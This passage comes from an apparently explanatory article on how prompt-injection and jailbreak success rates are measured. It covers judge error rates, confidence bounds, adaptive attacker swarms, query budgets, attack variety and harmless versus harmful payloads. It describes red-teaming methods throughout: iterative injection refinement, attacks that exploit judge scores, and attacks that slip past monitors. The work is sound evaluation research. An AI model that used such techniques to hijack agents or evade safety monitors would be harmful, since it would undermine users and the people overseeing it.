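where B is the Beta function. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 49, the average one-shot rate is again 2% and the formula simplifies to *N* / (*N* + 49), or 67% for 100 attempts. This approach could save a lot of compute, but a few attempts per goal can't distinguish a goal that succeeds once in a thousand tries from one that never does. The prediction for a large *N* depends heavily on such goals. A Beta distribution also gives every goal some chance of success, so the predicted rate always approaches 100% eventually, even if a defence makes some goals impossible.

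All of these calculations require the attempts to differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an attack that sent the same text 100 times per goal to a model running at temperature zero with a fixed seed, which removes the deliberate randomness from its responses. The responses could differ only because of small variations in how the server grouped its calculations, so the attack was credited with 100 attempts when it effectively had little more than one. The paper recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct responses to each goal by the number of attempts. In its own main experiments, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00.

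### Errors by the judge

A judge can miss a real success or count a failure as one. Let α be the true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With one attempt per goal, the ASR that the evaluator should expect to report is

expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

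Suppose attacks on the email assistant succeed 1% of the time, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. Of 1,000 attempts, 10 succeed and 990 fail. The judge labels 9 of the real successes and about 50 of the failures as successes. The reported ASR is therefore about 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate, and only about 15% of the reported successes are real. False positives matter most when a system is hard to attack, just as a detector's false alarms matter most when injections are rare.

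In principle the evaluator can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This correction works well only if the error rates are known precisely. In the example, using the correct FPR of 5% recovers the true rate of 1%. Assuming an FPR of 4% would give 2.2%, and assuming 6% would give a negative rate, which is impossible. A few dozen hand-labelled responses are too few to estimate the FPR precisely enough to correct an ASR this low.

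Judges also make different errors on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems, each with a true success rate of 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. But the expected ASR is 0.46 for the first system and 0.60 for the second. These figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the second. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would hide this difference.

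Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. The choice of judge therefore changed which model appeared safer.

Nguyen and colleagues graded their eight jailbreaks in three ways. The first looked for stock refusal phrases and counted any response without one as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third was a language model, Qwen3-30B, which followed written instructions to check whether a response refused the request and how specific and convincing it was. These are the results for three of the jailbreaks, averaged over the three target models:

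| Jailbreak | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first of the eight under the first two methods and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 responses that the classifier's scoring model had selected for Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those 31 contained no refusal, but they didn't help the attacker.

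None of the three judges was consistently the strictest, and their disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues did not check the Qwen3 judge against independent human labels. Qwen3-30B also wrote the persuasive requests, and these did best when the same model graded the responses, so a judge may favour attacks that its own model helped to create. Nguyen and colleagues ran the tests only once, on three small models, so they make no claim of statistical significance. A 93-point gap between two judges is far too large to be chance, but some of the smaller differences may be.

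Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured how different kinds of judge fail. A classifier trained for the task recognised 97% of real successes, and 84% of the responses it flagged were real successes. Three general chat models used as judges recognised only 6% to 65% of real successes, though 81% to 94% of the responses they flagged were real successes. If half of all attacks succeeded, the worst of these three would find successes in 3% of attacks and the best in 33%. Gao recommends that papers adjust the ASR for the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are real successes. For these three judges, that would lower a rate that is already much too low, so the evaluator also needs to correct for missed successes.

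### False positives over many attempts

The more attempts an attacker makes, the more chances the judge has to count a failure as a success. If the judge has a false positive rate of *f* and its mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one false positive in *k* failed attempts is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false positive rate of 1% would produce an attack success rate of 39.5% after 50 attempts per goal, even if every attempt had failed.

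An exact search for a random marker has a much lower FPR, apart from cases such as a refusal that quotes the marker, but even a small FPR can inflate the ASR over many attempts. With an FPR of 0.1% and 800 attempts per goal, the reported ASR would be about 55% with no real successes. This assumes that the errors are independent, which may not be true in practice. If a judge wrongly marks responses as successes only when the goal has a particular feature, the false positives will be concentrated on a few goals and the reported ASR will grow more slowly with the number of attempts.

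*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) studied this with human labels for 6,642 jailbreak responses that an automatic judge had marked as harmful. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful. The percentages printed beside the counts are reversed, but the counts fit the paper's report that responses with higher harm ratings were rarer. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. This overstates how bad the judges are in general, because the collection excludes easy cases such as plain refusals. But an ASR is determined by the responses that a judge marks as harmful, which are the kind in this collection.

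The jailbreak that benefited most from false positives was best-of-N, which makes small random changes to a request and samples up to 10,000 responses. Nobody designed it to fool judges, but it produces so many responses that some are bound to cross the judge's threshold by mistake. Attacks that use the judge's score to guide their search can exploit the judge more directly, because the search keeps any wording that wrongly gets a high score. Nasr and colleagues note that automated judges in general are vulnerable because they are usually machine learning models, so an attacker can find inputs that they misclassify, as with the target model. Even a simple numerical score can be exploited, as in the attack on StruQ that raised its score by repeating a string.

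Attacks can also cause errors in the opposite direction. Gao used a gradient search to flip the trained classifier's label on 21 of 30 responses that it had correctly and confidently marked as harmful. The search required access to the classifier's weights, and an attacker seeking a high ASR would have no reason to run it. But the vulnerability matters if the same classifier also filters a deployed system's responses.

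In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model on a judge's scores, so they checked how much of its success was real. They counted a response as harmful only if the judge scored it above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, which should reduce false positives. One of them then labelled a random sample of the flagged responses without knowing which attack or target had produced them. They found that automated judges overstated ASR by up to 213%, enough to make a true rate of 20% look like 63%. After correction, their attack's ASR was still well above that of the strongest alternative.

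To correct the rate, Limbach and colleagues estimated the precision *r* of the judge from the labelled sample. If the judge flagged *K* responses for a goal, the probability that at least one of them is real is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*K*

and the corrected ASR is the average of this over all goals. With a precision of 22%, a goal with one flagged response would count as 0.22 of a success, and a goal with ten as 0.92. Schwinn and colleagues likewise found that evaluations become more reliable with several flagged responses per goal. The correction assumes that the judge's mistakes on one goal are independent of each other, which is doubtful. If the judge misunderstands what a goal requires, it could be wrong about all ten responses. Reading at least one flagged response for every goal would be slower, but it would catch this.

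### How much chance can explain

Even with a perfect judge, an ASR from a limited number of goals is uncertain. Gao's 21 successes in 30 tries are a rate of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 86%. Intervals calculated in this way contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The usual approximation for a rate *q* measured in *n* independent trials is

*q* ± 1.96 · √( *q*(1 − *q*) / *n* )

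Because *n* is under a square root, halving the width of the interval takes four times as many trials. Suppose two defences let through 70% and 50% of attacks, each measured on a different set of 30 goals. The 95% interval for the difference is 20 points plus or minus 24, so the test can't show which defence is better. Testing both defences on the same goals usually helps, because the evaluator can then see which goals the attacker achieved against only one of them.

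The approximation breaks down when no attack succeeds, since it gives an interval of 0% to 0%. The evaluator should instead ask how high the true rate could be before a run of *n* failures becomes implausible. If the success probability is *p*, the probability of *n* independent failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After no successes in 100 trials, the 95% upper limit on *p* is about 3%, and after none in 30 it is about 10%.

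Even if the success rate per attempt is at most 3%, an attacker who can keep trying may have a high chance of succeeding. Suppose an evaluator makes *n* independent attempts at a single goal and all of them fail. If the true success rate is at the upper limit, the probability that another *n* attempts all fail is only 5%. The test therefore can't rule out a 95% chance that an attacker with the same number of attempts would succeed at least once.

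A model that produces no harmful responses when each request is sent once can still produce them when requests are repeated. In their main test, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak to Llama 2 7B, once each, and the Qwen3 judge counted no successes. That result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%. They then sampled 100 responses to each request, and the judge found at least one success for half of the requests. In an informal reading by hand, the figure was about 42%. The single-attempt and repeated-sampling results are consistent, because if all of the requests were equally hard, a success probability of 0.7% per response would be enough for about half of them to succeed at least once in 100 attempts.

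These formulas apply to independent trials, and repeated attempts at the same goal aren't fully independent. A test with 50 goals and 100 attempts at each produces 5,000 results. If every goal either always succeeds or always fails, those results provide no more information about new goals than a single attempt at each of the 50 would. Most tests fall somewhere between this case and full independence. A common approach is to calculate one result per goal and base the interval on the number of goals.

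Adaptive attempts are not independent even for a single goal, because the attacker uses each failure to choose what to try next. Let *p*ⱼ be the probability that attempt *j* succeeds if all of the earlier ones have failed. The at-least-once rate over *k* attempts is then

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₖ)

Suppose an attacker model has a 1% chance of success on each of its first five attempts against the email assistant, then discovers that the assistant trusts calendar notices and has a 20% chance on each of the next five. Its at-least-once rate over ten attempts is 69%. Someone who assumed that the first five attempts were typical would predict 10%. The same assumption would overestimate the rate if the attacker kept repeating one unsuccessful approach after the fifth attempt, because the rate would stay at 5%.

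The limit of 3/*n* therefore doesn't apply to 100 failed queries in one adaptive search. The whole search is a single trial, because later queries depend on the results of earlier ones. To get an interval, the evaluator has to restart the attacker several times. If 20 complete and independent searches for the same goal all failed, the 95% upper limit on the chance that another search succeeds would be about 14%. Nguyen and colleagues recommend repeating the search but did not do so, as it takes many more queries.

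A confidence interval also covers only the error from limited data. In the earlier example, the true success rate was 1% and the judge's mistakes raised the reported rate to 5.9%. With 10,000 independent attempts, the 95% interval would be roughly 5.4% to 6.3%. More data would narrow the interval without moving it closer to 1%.

### EVUS and the problem of thresholds

Many judges give a score, so the evaluator has to choose a threshold above which a response counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B instructions from StrongREJECT, which rates how specific and how convincing a response is, each from 1 to 5, and converts the ratings to a score between 0 and 1. Refusals get 0. If a success requires a score of more than 0.5, a response rated 3 on both scales fails because it scores 0.5, but one more point on either scale would make it a success.

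Limbach and colleagues propose a measure called Expected Volume Under the Surface (EVUS), which avoids choosing either a threshold or a number of attempts. For each goal, the evaluator collects *m* responses with scores between 0 and 1. At a threshold τ, some number *c*(τ) of them count as successes. The formula for drawing *n* responses from the *m* then gives an expected success rate:

EASR(*n*, τ) = 1 − C(*m* − *c*(τ), *n*) / C(*m*, *n*)

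EVUS is the average of this over every *n* from 1 to *m* and every threshold from 0 to 1, and then over all goals. Limbach and colleagues illustrate it with four responses per goal and an ASR threshold of 0.5:

| Judge's scores | ASR | EVUS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.49, 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.51, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |

They use these cases to criticize ASR. A tiny change in a score can move the rate from 0 to 1. The last two rows have the same ASR, although one has a single borderline response and the other has four severe ones. ASR also doesn't show whether an attack needed one attempt or all four. They also argue that false positives push ASR towards 100% as attempts increase, whatever the attack does.

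EVUS solves the first problem and reduces the others, but it introduces new assumptions. It ranks the first row above the second, which makes sense only if a score of 0.49 represents nearly half of the worst possible harm. Judges' scores may not be proportional to harm. The StrongREJECT score, for example, measures how specific and convincing a text is, but a vague threat could do more damage than a precise recipe that doesn't work.

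For a harmless goal with a yes-or-no judge, such as printing a word, every response scores 0 or 1 and the threshold drops out. The formula for one goal then reduces to

EVUS = *c*(*m* + 1) / (*m*(*c* + 1))

which is close to *c*/(*c* + 1) when *m* is large. One success in 512 attempts gives 0.50, three give 0.75, and 50 give 0.98. So EVUS separates rare successes from one another but hardly distinguishes an attack that works a tenth of the time from one that always works. A single false positive is enough to raise a goal from 0 to 0.50. If every attempt fails and the judge has an FPR of 1%, the expected EVUS over 512 attempts is 0.81, compared with an at-least-once ASR of 0.99. The result also depends on *m*, since one success in four attempts gives 0.63 and one in 512 gives 0.50, although the second attack is far weaker.

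Limbach and colleagues themselves used EVUS mainly to choose settings while developing their attack, and they report their main results as ASR. Nguyen and colleagues warn against merging several properties of an attack into one number, because this can hide the individual properties. They recommend publishing a curve of goals achieved against the number of attempts, and reporting the severity of the responses separately. With a yes-or-no judge, EVUS is the average height of that curve, so readers can calculate EVUS from the curve but can't recover the curve from EVUS.

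## How the result depends on the attacker

An ASR depends on both the attacker and the target system, and it can change greatly when a different attacker is used against the same target. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran several attacker models against the same targets in the same 100 scenarios. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven targets, an attacker running on Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in none of the scenarios within 150 queries, while an attacker running on Argon itself succeeded in 13.

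The program around the attacker model also affects ASR. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) describes a competition in which every entrant used the same open model, gpt-oss-20b. Entrants could change only the program that wrote the model's prompts, kept its records and read its output. ASR still varied by 23.3 percentage points between the attacking programs.

### Refinement or extra tries

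Tests of adaptive attackers often compare one attempt with many. For BrowseSafe++, the benchmark of web pages, Chen and colleagues built an attacker that starts with the injection found on a page and rewrites it after each failure. A program checks which parts of the attack goal the agent carried out, a critic model reads the record of the run to work out why the attack failed, and another model writes the next version. The attacker gets up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks, counting the original injection as the first.

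| Target | Original injection, one try | Up to 64 attempts | Most that 64 repeats could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 31% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 93% |

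The original injections are a poor way to rank the targets. With them, Kimi K2 looked safer than Claude Sonnet 5, but once the attacker could adapt, Kimi K2 was the easiest of the seven models to hijack and Sonnet 5 was the hardest. The attacker succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 314 tasks, and on 284 of those it also succeeded against all six other models.

The last column gives an upper limit on the success rate an attacker could reach by repeating the original injection 64 times. It comes from putting the one-try rate into the formula for the at-least-once rate. For Kimi K2 the limit is 31%, far below the measured 95%. Kimi K2's one-try rate of 0.59% is based on only six successes, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval would raise the limit to just 56%. Changing the injection must therefore have contributed a lot against Kimi K2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. For Sonnet 5 the limit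 is higher than the measured rate, so the calculation can't show whether changing the injection helped.

An attacker might also do just as well by writing 64 new injections without seeing any results. To separate the effect of feedback from the effect of changing the text, an evaluator has to give two attackers the same number of attempts and show the results to only one of them.

Jain and colleagues ran this comparison on three scenarios. In their benchmark, an attacker model tries to make the target break a rule of its task, for example by getting it to accept a forged change to a paper's review scores. The target starts each round with no memory of earlier rounds. The attacker succeeded in 13 of 36 runs when it could see its previous attempts and the target's responses, and in none of 36 when it could not. It had up to 15 attempts per run in both cases. The difference is too large to attribute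 to chance, but part of it may arise because an attacker with no record of its attempts writes nearly the same injection 15 times.

A test at Google DeepMind had the opposite result. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreaks instead of injections. Their attacker had to get a harmful hacking request past a monitor and obtain a harmful answer from the model behind it. It had ten turns, with feedback after each on whether it had passed the monitor and whether the answer was harmful. The researchers ran the attacker 20 times on each of 100 requests.

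They used the formula for the at-least-once rate to estimate how often the attacker would have succeeded by repeating its first turn independently. For example, if 4 of the 20 runs succeeded on the first turn, at least one of ten independent tries would succeed 89% of the time. Averaged over the 100 requests, this estimate was higher than the adaptive attacker's actual success rate for every number of turns above one. The method slightly favours the adaptive attacker, because random error in the first-turn counts lowers the average estimate for independent tries.

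Kramár and colleagues then used an automated search to improve the attacker's prompt, which raised its first-turn success rate from 20% to 26%. Independent tries still did better than the adaptive version. Showing the attacker three successes and failures from other runs put the adaptive version ahead, but only negligibly. They ultimately used a single turn for their main results.

The two findings may be compatible. First attempts worked about a fifth of the time in the jailbreak test, so starting again was a good use of a query. In the three injection scenarios, attempts made without feedback never worked, so the attacker had little to gain from more of them. Feedback may matter most when a system is hard to attack, which is also when a low ASR is most likely to reassure people. But the tasks and attackers differed in many other ways, and neither study tested this explanation.

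How well refinement works also depends on whether the target keeps earlier attempts in its conversation history. In another experiment with three scenarios by Jain and colleagues, the attacker succeeded in 31 of 54 runs when the target started each round with a new conversation, and in 17 of 54 when it kept the old one. The higher figure is probably more relevant to an assistant that reads each morning's mail in a new session.

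### Query budget and attacker model

The attacker in the Google DeepMind swarm study is 16 copies of one model in eight teams of two. Each copy can test up to 20 injections, for a total of up to 320 queries per scenario. The copies post notes for one another and can look up the best injections found so far. Each team starts with a written strategy that worked in earlier runs.

In each scenario, the attacker writes an injection to get the model to make a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request. In one, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the model log a blood pressure reading. A program counts an attack as successful only if the model calls the right tool with almost exactly the right details.

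Kurakin and colleagues report an attack resistance rate, which is the share of scenarios in which none of the first *k* queries succeeds. Subtracting it from 100% gives the at-least-once ASR. These are some of their resistance rates:

| Target | 3.6 Flash attacker, 150 queries | 3.8 Flash attacker, 150 queries | Argon attacker, 150 queries | Argon attacker, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
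| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |

Attacker strength had a large but uneven effect. Average resistance across all seven targets was 39% to 42% against the three Flash models and 23% against Argon. An evaluator who moved from 3.6 Flash to 3.8 Flash and saw little change might have concluded that a better attacker would make no difference.

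Kurakin and colleagues suggest that a model's skill at prompt injection correlates with its skill at other kinds of hacking. Argon scored 87.4% on a benchmark that tests exploiting software flaws, and the next best attacker, GLM-5.3, scored 54.4%. But GLM-5.3 did no better against Argon than Kimi K3, which scored only 32.2% on the benchmark. With only five attackers, the link is plausible but not established.

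The query budget mattered even for Argon, the most robust target. Attacks hijacked it in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and in 34% within the maximum of 320. If every query had been equally likely to succeed, the rate at 320 queries would have been at most 26%. The swarm may have improved as it went, but with 100 scenarios the difference could also be chance.

A short test can also make a defence look more useful than it is. Chen and colleagues put their small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and ran the same adaptive attack with and without it:

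| | Original injection | Within 8 attempts | Within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the detector | 4.00% | 78.91% | 93.55% |
| With the detector | 1.37% | 60.35% | 84.18% |

The detector lowered the ASR by 19 points after eight attempts and by 9 points after 64. It also slowed the attacker, raising the average number of attempts from 10 to 17, counting each failed search as 64. That delay might be useful against an attacker who could send only a few emails before someone noticed. Of the attacker's 862 successes against the protected agent, 848 were on pages that the detector had let through.

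The result also depends on what an attacker may carry over from one goal to the next. In the main runs of the swarm study, the list of strategies stayed fixed. Kurakin and colleagues also tried starting with an empty list and adding to it after each success, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target and Argon as the attacker. Resistance at 150 queries was 35% when the list stayed empty and 5% when it could grow. An attacker with a growing list does better on later scenarios because it can reuse what worked on earlier ones, so the result depends on the number of scenarios and their order. Argon's own resistance of 66% comes from runs with a fixed list, and an attacker that kept learning might well push it lower.

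### Variety of attacks

An attacker can reach a high ASR with one trick that works almost everywhere, and the variety of its tricks is hard to measure. Jain and colleagues pooled the results of three attacker models and counted distinct successful injections, treating two in the same scenario as duplicates only if their text matched exactly. The pool contained 25 distinct injections against Claude Opus 4.6, 30 against GPT-5.4 and 53 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best single attacker had 15, 16 and 24, respectively.

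Those totals equal the numbers of successful runs, so no two successes in the same scenario had the same text. The pool also had three times as many runs as any one attacker. The comparison therefore shows that more runs produced more successes, and it is weak evidence that the attackers found different weaknesses.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined variety from the defender's side. Developers often retrain their model to resist the injections that an attacker finds. If a stronger attacker finds more weaknesses, training on its injections should produce a more robust model. *PIPETTE* tested this with two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Against the small open model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of 560 training tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

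They then retrained the model on each collection and attacked the retrained models with three methods that neither collection contained. They did the same with Llama-3.1-8B, and tried two ways of retraining, either rewarding the model for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection or having it imitate recorded correct behaviour. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful of the three methods hijacked the retrained model on.

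| Model and retraining | Retrained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Retrained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewards | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker model in three of the four comparisons, but only the top row shows a sizeable difference. That gap is 20 points, plus or minus 21 if the two results are treated as separate samples, so chance could explain it. The other gaps are one or two tasks. The Llama rows are also weak evidence, because the two attackers there had found almost the same number of injections. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The percentages therefore apply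 to tasks known to be vulnerable and would probably be lower on ordinary tasks.

The results cast doubt on the idea that finding more attacks means finding more weaknesses. He and colleagues think both attackers mostly reworded a few strategies. PISmith's bonus for variety shrinks once its attacks start to work. RL-Hammer rewards injections for being worded differently from one another, but its developers reported that it earned this reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

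To measure strategies instead of wording, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection diverted the agent. A program reduced these descriptions to a small set of recurring strategies. A language model then rated, from 0 to 1, how well that set explained attacks from a separate collection. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising after the first two of nine stages.

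PIPETTE, their own attacker, uses a similar rating as part of its reward. A successful injection earns an extra

1 − *E*

where *E* is how fully the strategies already found explain it, and a failed injection earns nothing extra. An injection that repeats a known trick in new words has an *E* near 1 and gains almost nothing. PIPETTE's collection reached a score of about 0.60 on the same separate attacks.

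That score calls for some caution because, as Help Net Security notes, the researchers have not checked the language model's ratings against human judgement. The separate collection also contains only one kind of attack, which imitates the format of a chat, so a high score on it does not prove broad coverage.

Models retrained with PIPETTE held up better, with adaptive attackers hijacking them on 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks. But PIPETTE also changes the retraining itself, so these figures don't show how much variety contributed. The attackers in these tests used a 4-billion-parameter model and made about 250 attempts per task. Given the swarm results, a much stronger attacker might succeed more often.

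### Human attackers and replayed attacks

In a public competition run by Nasr and colleagues, participants collectively broke 100% of a selected subset of AgentDojo scenarios, while the automated search broke 69%. An evaluator who relied on the search alone would have recorded almost a third of those scenarios as safe when people could break them. The 100% combines all participants' results, so it doesn't show that a typical participant would do better than the search.

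People have some advantages that a larger query budget won't give a model. Jain and colleagues point out that people can pursue strategies that models have learned to refuse, and that a model can only try attacks it is able to write.

Human attacks succeed much less often when evaluators save them and replay them against another system. Kurakin and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the attacks replayed from Gray Swan's arena, a large public competition, succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Replayed attacks are a static test set even when people wrote them, so this low rate doesn't show that people can no longer break these models.

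To measure how well attacks transfer between models, Jain and colleagues took the injections from 62 successful automated runs and replayed each run three times against each of three models. The attacks succeeded again in 67% of trials against the model they had been developed on and in 12% against the others. Attacks developed on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, but attacks developed on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A low success rate on replayed attacks therefore partly reflects that they were not developed for that model, and attacks saved from a weaker model may be an especially poor test of a stronger one.

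### Reading a developer's reported rate

Developers publish rates for their own models, and the swarm study shows how far apart such rates can be for a single one. Google DeepMind's researchers attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash under several sets of conditions:

| Scenarios | Attacker model | Queries per scenario | Defences outside the model | Hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 from AgentDojo | GLM-5.3 | 25 | On | 7.5% |
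| 100 new ones | GLM-5.3 | 150 | Off | 89% |
| 100 new ones | Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | Off | 97% |
| 100 new ones | Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | Off | 99% |

The first two rows use the same attacker model, so its strength can't explain the jump from 7.5% to 89%. The budget, the defences and the scenarios, including whether the injected goal was openly malicious, all changed between the two rows, so the figures don't show which change mattered most. The rates with the defences off measure what the model contributes on its own, but a customer would normally use it with those defences on.

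Outsiders can seldom check such figures. Kurakin and colleagues say most developers of adaptive attackers withhold their code or models for fear of misuse. The one openly available attacker they could run for comparison, from the Prompt Siren toolkit, succeeded in 2 of the 80 AgentDojo scenarios, while theirs succeeded in 6. Anyone who tested Gemini 3.6 Flash with that tool alone would have measured an ASR of 2.5%, although a strong private attacker could hijack the model in nearly every new scenario once the outside defences were off.

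A confidence interval doesn't cover the uncertainty that comes from the choice of attacker. When the attacker running on Gemini 3.8 Flash failed against Argon in all 100 scenarios, the usual calculation would put the 95% upper limit on its success rate at about 3%. That limit applies only to the same attacker with the same 150 queries. The attacker running on Argon succeeded in 13 of those scenarios with no more queries, and in 34 when it had 320.

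A low ASR shows only that the attacker tested rarely succeeded within its query limit. The result is more useful if the attacker was the strongest available and its success rate had stopped rising well before it reached that limit. In the main test by Jain and colleagues, the success rate was still rising when the attackers reached their limit of 15 rounds.

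## From success on a harmless goal to real harm

An evaluator who has made the email assistant print "Hacked!" usually wants to know something else, such as whether an attacker could make it forward the worker's mail. Four things have to be true before success on the harmless goal implies real damage, and each needs its own evidence:

| What has to be true | How it can fail | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
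| The attack structure gains control with a harmless payload | The judge made a mistake, or the winning attack was lucky | Fresh, correctly graded runs |
| It still gains control with a harmful payload | The model refuses, or another check blocks the action | The same structure, unchanged, with a harmful payload |
| The system completes the harmful task competently | It forwards the wrong messages or gives a useless answer | The system's log and final state, or an expert's reading of the answer |
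| The result causes damage outside the test | The real assistant can't send mail, or the worker notices in time | Facts about the deployed system, its users and past incidents |

If the only evidence is that a detector passed the injection, even the first row is unsupported, because the assistant never acted on it.

The table might suggest that harmful attacks can only succeed less often than harmless ones. But an attack structure can fail with the harmless payload and work with the harmful one. Let *a* be the share of structures that work with the harmless payload. Let *s* be the share of those that also work with the harmful payload, and let *f* be the share of the remaining structures that work only with the harmful payload. The success rate with the harmful payload is then

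*h* = *a* · *s* + (1 − *a*) · *f*

This formula has the same form as the one for a judge that makes errors. Suppose *s* is 40% and *f* is 5%. If 60% of structures work with the harmless payload, *h* is 26%, so the proxy greatly overstates the risk. If only 5% work with the harmless payload, *h* is 6.75%, so the proxy understates it. About 70% of the harmful successes then come from structures the evaluator would have discarded as failures.

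### Harmless and harmful payloads compared

In *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared harmless and harmful payloads directly. They combined 37 applications with 185 injected tasks and 21 attack instructions, which tell the model to carry out the injected task. Of the injected tasks, 86 requested something that model developers' usage policies allow, such as analysing a trend in car sales, and 99 requested something the policies prohibit, such as help with fraud. They counted an attack as successful if a judging model found the response relevant to the injected task and not a refusal.

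On Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 48.44% for tasks that complied with the policies and 13.29% for tasks that broke them. On GPT-5-mini the rates were 43.14% and 10.26%. The gap was remarkably stable across conditions. These are averages over Llama 3, Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini:

| Application | Attack instruction | Policy-compliant task | Policy-breaking task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real application | Simple | 62.3% | 17.4% |
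| Real application | Complex | 42.7% | 11.2% |
| Laboratory task | Simple | 36.8% | 9.6% |
| Laboratory task | Complex | 18.0% | 4.7% |

In every row, the compliant rate is 3.6 to 3.9 times the rate for harmful payloads. Someone who saw only the compliant column would rank the four conditions correctly but would expect almost four times as many harmful successes as there were. This is good evidence for using harmless payloads to compare broad kinds of attack. The complex instructions included jailbreaks, which people write to get past refusals, but still did worse than the simple ones when the payload was harmful.

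The averages combine harmful tasks with very different success rates. On Llama 3, 32 of the 99 tasks never succeeded in any of the 777 combinations of application and attack instruction, while eight succeeded more than half the time. The most successful tasks were mostly requests to add misleading or political text to an answer, such as an invented celebrity scandal. Tasks that always failed included requests for malware and for help with violence. Dividing the success rate on a harmless goal by four would therefore give a poor estimate for any particular harmful goal.

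Defences can also change the size of the gap. In a smaller test on Llama 3, Cui and colleagues found that a training defence called SecAlign cut the success rate of compliant injections by about two thirds, from 48.56% to 15.66%. It cut the rate for policy-breaking injections by 85%, from 13.99% to 2.10%. A test with only harmless payloads would have missed part of the benefit. But the detector InjecGuard let through nearly the same share of each, 19.9% of compliant injections and 18.8% of policy-breaking ones. This fits if the gap comes mainly from the model's own refusals, as Cui and colleagues believe. The two shares won't be similar for every detector, since Biswas found that the larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed far more injections when they only changed the form of an answer.

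Differences in wording, rather than harm, may explain some of the gap. The injected tasks came from several collections, so the two groups probably differ in wording as well as content. Cui and colleagues found that tasks phrased as commands drew more of Llama 3's attention away from its original instructions than questions or statements did. If more of the harmful tasks were questions, that would explain part of the gap. A cleaner test would compare pairs of tasks worded identically except for their objects.

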